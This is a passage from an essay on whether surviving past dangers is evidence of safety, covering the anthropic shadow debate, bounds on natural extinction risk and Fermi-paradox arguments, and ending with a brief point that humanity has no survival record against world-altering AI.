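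People have occasionally used a calculation in place of a trial that could be fatal. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. Their theory was good enough to answer that question without a trial. But calculations can be badly wrong even in a well-understood field. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had missed an important reaction in the lithium fuel.

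Carlsmith argues for some confidence by citing the Moon landing, which succeeded on its first attempt because engineers had learned from enough similar but less dangerous situations. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with Newton's physics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries but fails near the speed of light. One early sign of this failure was a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The two examples suggest that the amount of successful testing matters less than whether the tests left anything unexplained and whether it could become important under the new conditions.

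### What does having survived tell an observer?

Observers can't find a terminal failure in their own past, because they would not exist if it had happened. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that observers may therefore underestimate the risk of such failures. They called this gap in the observable past an anthropic shadow.

Imagine a thousand planets with intelligent life. Each has a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe kills all observers on the planet 90% of the time.

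- 500 planets escape the catastrophe, and all of them still have observers.
- 500 are hit, and 50 of those still have observers.

Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50, or about 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. In general, if P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q the probability that it kills everyone, the share of surviving worlds that have experienced it is

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

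An observer who took the 9% as the true frequency would underestimate the true frequency by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches 1, the share approaches zero, whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues applied the idea to natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. The Moon's craters offer a partial check on how often impacts happen, since they remain whether or not anybody on Earth survives.

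The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear what a single civilisation should conclude from it. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the unobservable histories don't bias our estimates in the way that survivorship bias would. One way to see the problem is to ask how probable an observer's whole situation was, including the fact that they exist:

- no catastrophe, and observers: 1 − P
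- a catastrophe, and observers: P(1 − Q)

For a fixed Q, the factor 1 − Q is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect how an observer compares those values. A civilisation with a clean record should therefore treat a low P as more likely, exactly as it would if the catastrophe killed nobody. The shadow reappears only if observers take their own existence for granted and divide both probabilities by 1 − PQ.

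Suppose that, among the populations described at the beginning of this section, there are 100 in which one in 10,000 overreachers' failures is terminal, and 100 in which one in 100 is. After twenty periods, about 96 of the first kind remain and one of the second. A historian in a surviving population therefore almost certainly lives in one of the safer ones. She would be badly wrong to stay at even odds between the two kinds on the grounds that she couldn't have seen a terminal failure anyway.

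The philosopher John Leslie used the example of a firing squad to make a similar point. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he survives. His survival is evidence that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

Two critiques from 2023 reach the same conclusion with different arguments. Christopher King's *Anthropically Blind* argues that reasoning with an anthropic shadow is inconsistent, because someone who expected to reason that way later would want to stop themselves beforehand. Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* addresses the self-sampling assumption, under which observers reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who ever exist. Some people had thought this assumption supported the shadow, but Taylor replied that the people who lived before a catastrophe also count as observers. A dangerous world contains many of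 them and is less likely to contain anyone later, so finding oneself late is evidence that the world is fairly safe.

Thomas's side seems to have the better argument for a civilisation assessing its own risks. The older argument still applies to an explorer who visits only inhabited planets and counts their past catastrophes. If she ignores planets without survivors, she makes the same mistake as someone who inspects only the aircraft that return. The question is harder if the universe is so large that somebody was bound to survive somewhere, because philosophers disagree about whether the right evidence to use is then "somebody survived" or "we survived".

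Even if survival is evidence of safety, the strength of that evidence depends on how long people have faced the danger. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used humanity's roughly 200,000 years of existence to estimate an upper limit on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. Civilisation would have had a 44% chance of surviving until now even if they carried a 1% annual risk of ending it.

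As far as anyone knows, no AI that could take over the world has existed yet, so there is no record of humanity surviving one. Humanity's survival alongside weaker systems is evidence only about weaker systems. Under Thomas's argument, people can learn from having survived a dangerous trial, but not from a trial that hasn't begun.

### Do civilisations that overreach disappear?

Elimination might also work on whole civilisations, if others exist or have existed in the galaxy. Astronomers have found no sign of any. This is puzzling if civilisations often arise and spread, because one that steadily settled new star systems could cross the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed.

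Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that rapid growth may be unsustainable on the scale of the galaxy, as it sometimes is on Earth. Civilisations that grow too fast may use up their resources and collapse, while slower ones last without spreading everywhere. If so, the surviving civilisations would tend to be restrained, and others could exist even though we see no galactic empires.

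Robin Hanson had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He modelled colonists competing to reach unclaimed star systems. The first to arrive start the next colonies, so descendants of the fastest come to populate the frontier, even if they waste resources to travel faster. Colonists who stop to use a system carefully fall behind. Even if most civilisations preferred to stay at home, the few that didn't would come to occupy most of the settled systems.

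The two accounts differ over whether colonies fail separately or together. If a hundred civilisations each start with one star system, and one of them doubles its number of systems every thousand years while the others never expand, the expanding one will have 1,024 systems after ten thousand years, about 91% of the total. If each of its systems independently had a 40% chance of collapsing every thousand years, it would still grow by an average of 20% in that time, since 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But if all its systems collapsed together, with the same 40% chance, it would have a 0.6% chance of lasting the ten thousand years.

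Distance makes Hanson's outcome plausible, because a famine in one star system needn't affect another. Haqq-Misra and Baum's outcome becomes more plausible if the colonies depend on shared resources, fight one another or use the same faulty technology. The lack of visible alien civilisations doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because it could mean that expanding civilisations collapse, that they never arise, or that none has had time to reach Earth.

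Either process acts on a population of civilisations and does not protect one that is facing its first terminal risk. Like a new bank, a young civilisation may be reckless even if all the old ones are cautious. But a new bank can study the banks that failed before it opened, while humanity has found no other civilisation, surviving or extinct, that built advanced AI and could be studied in the same way.
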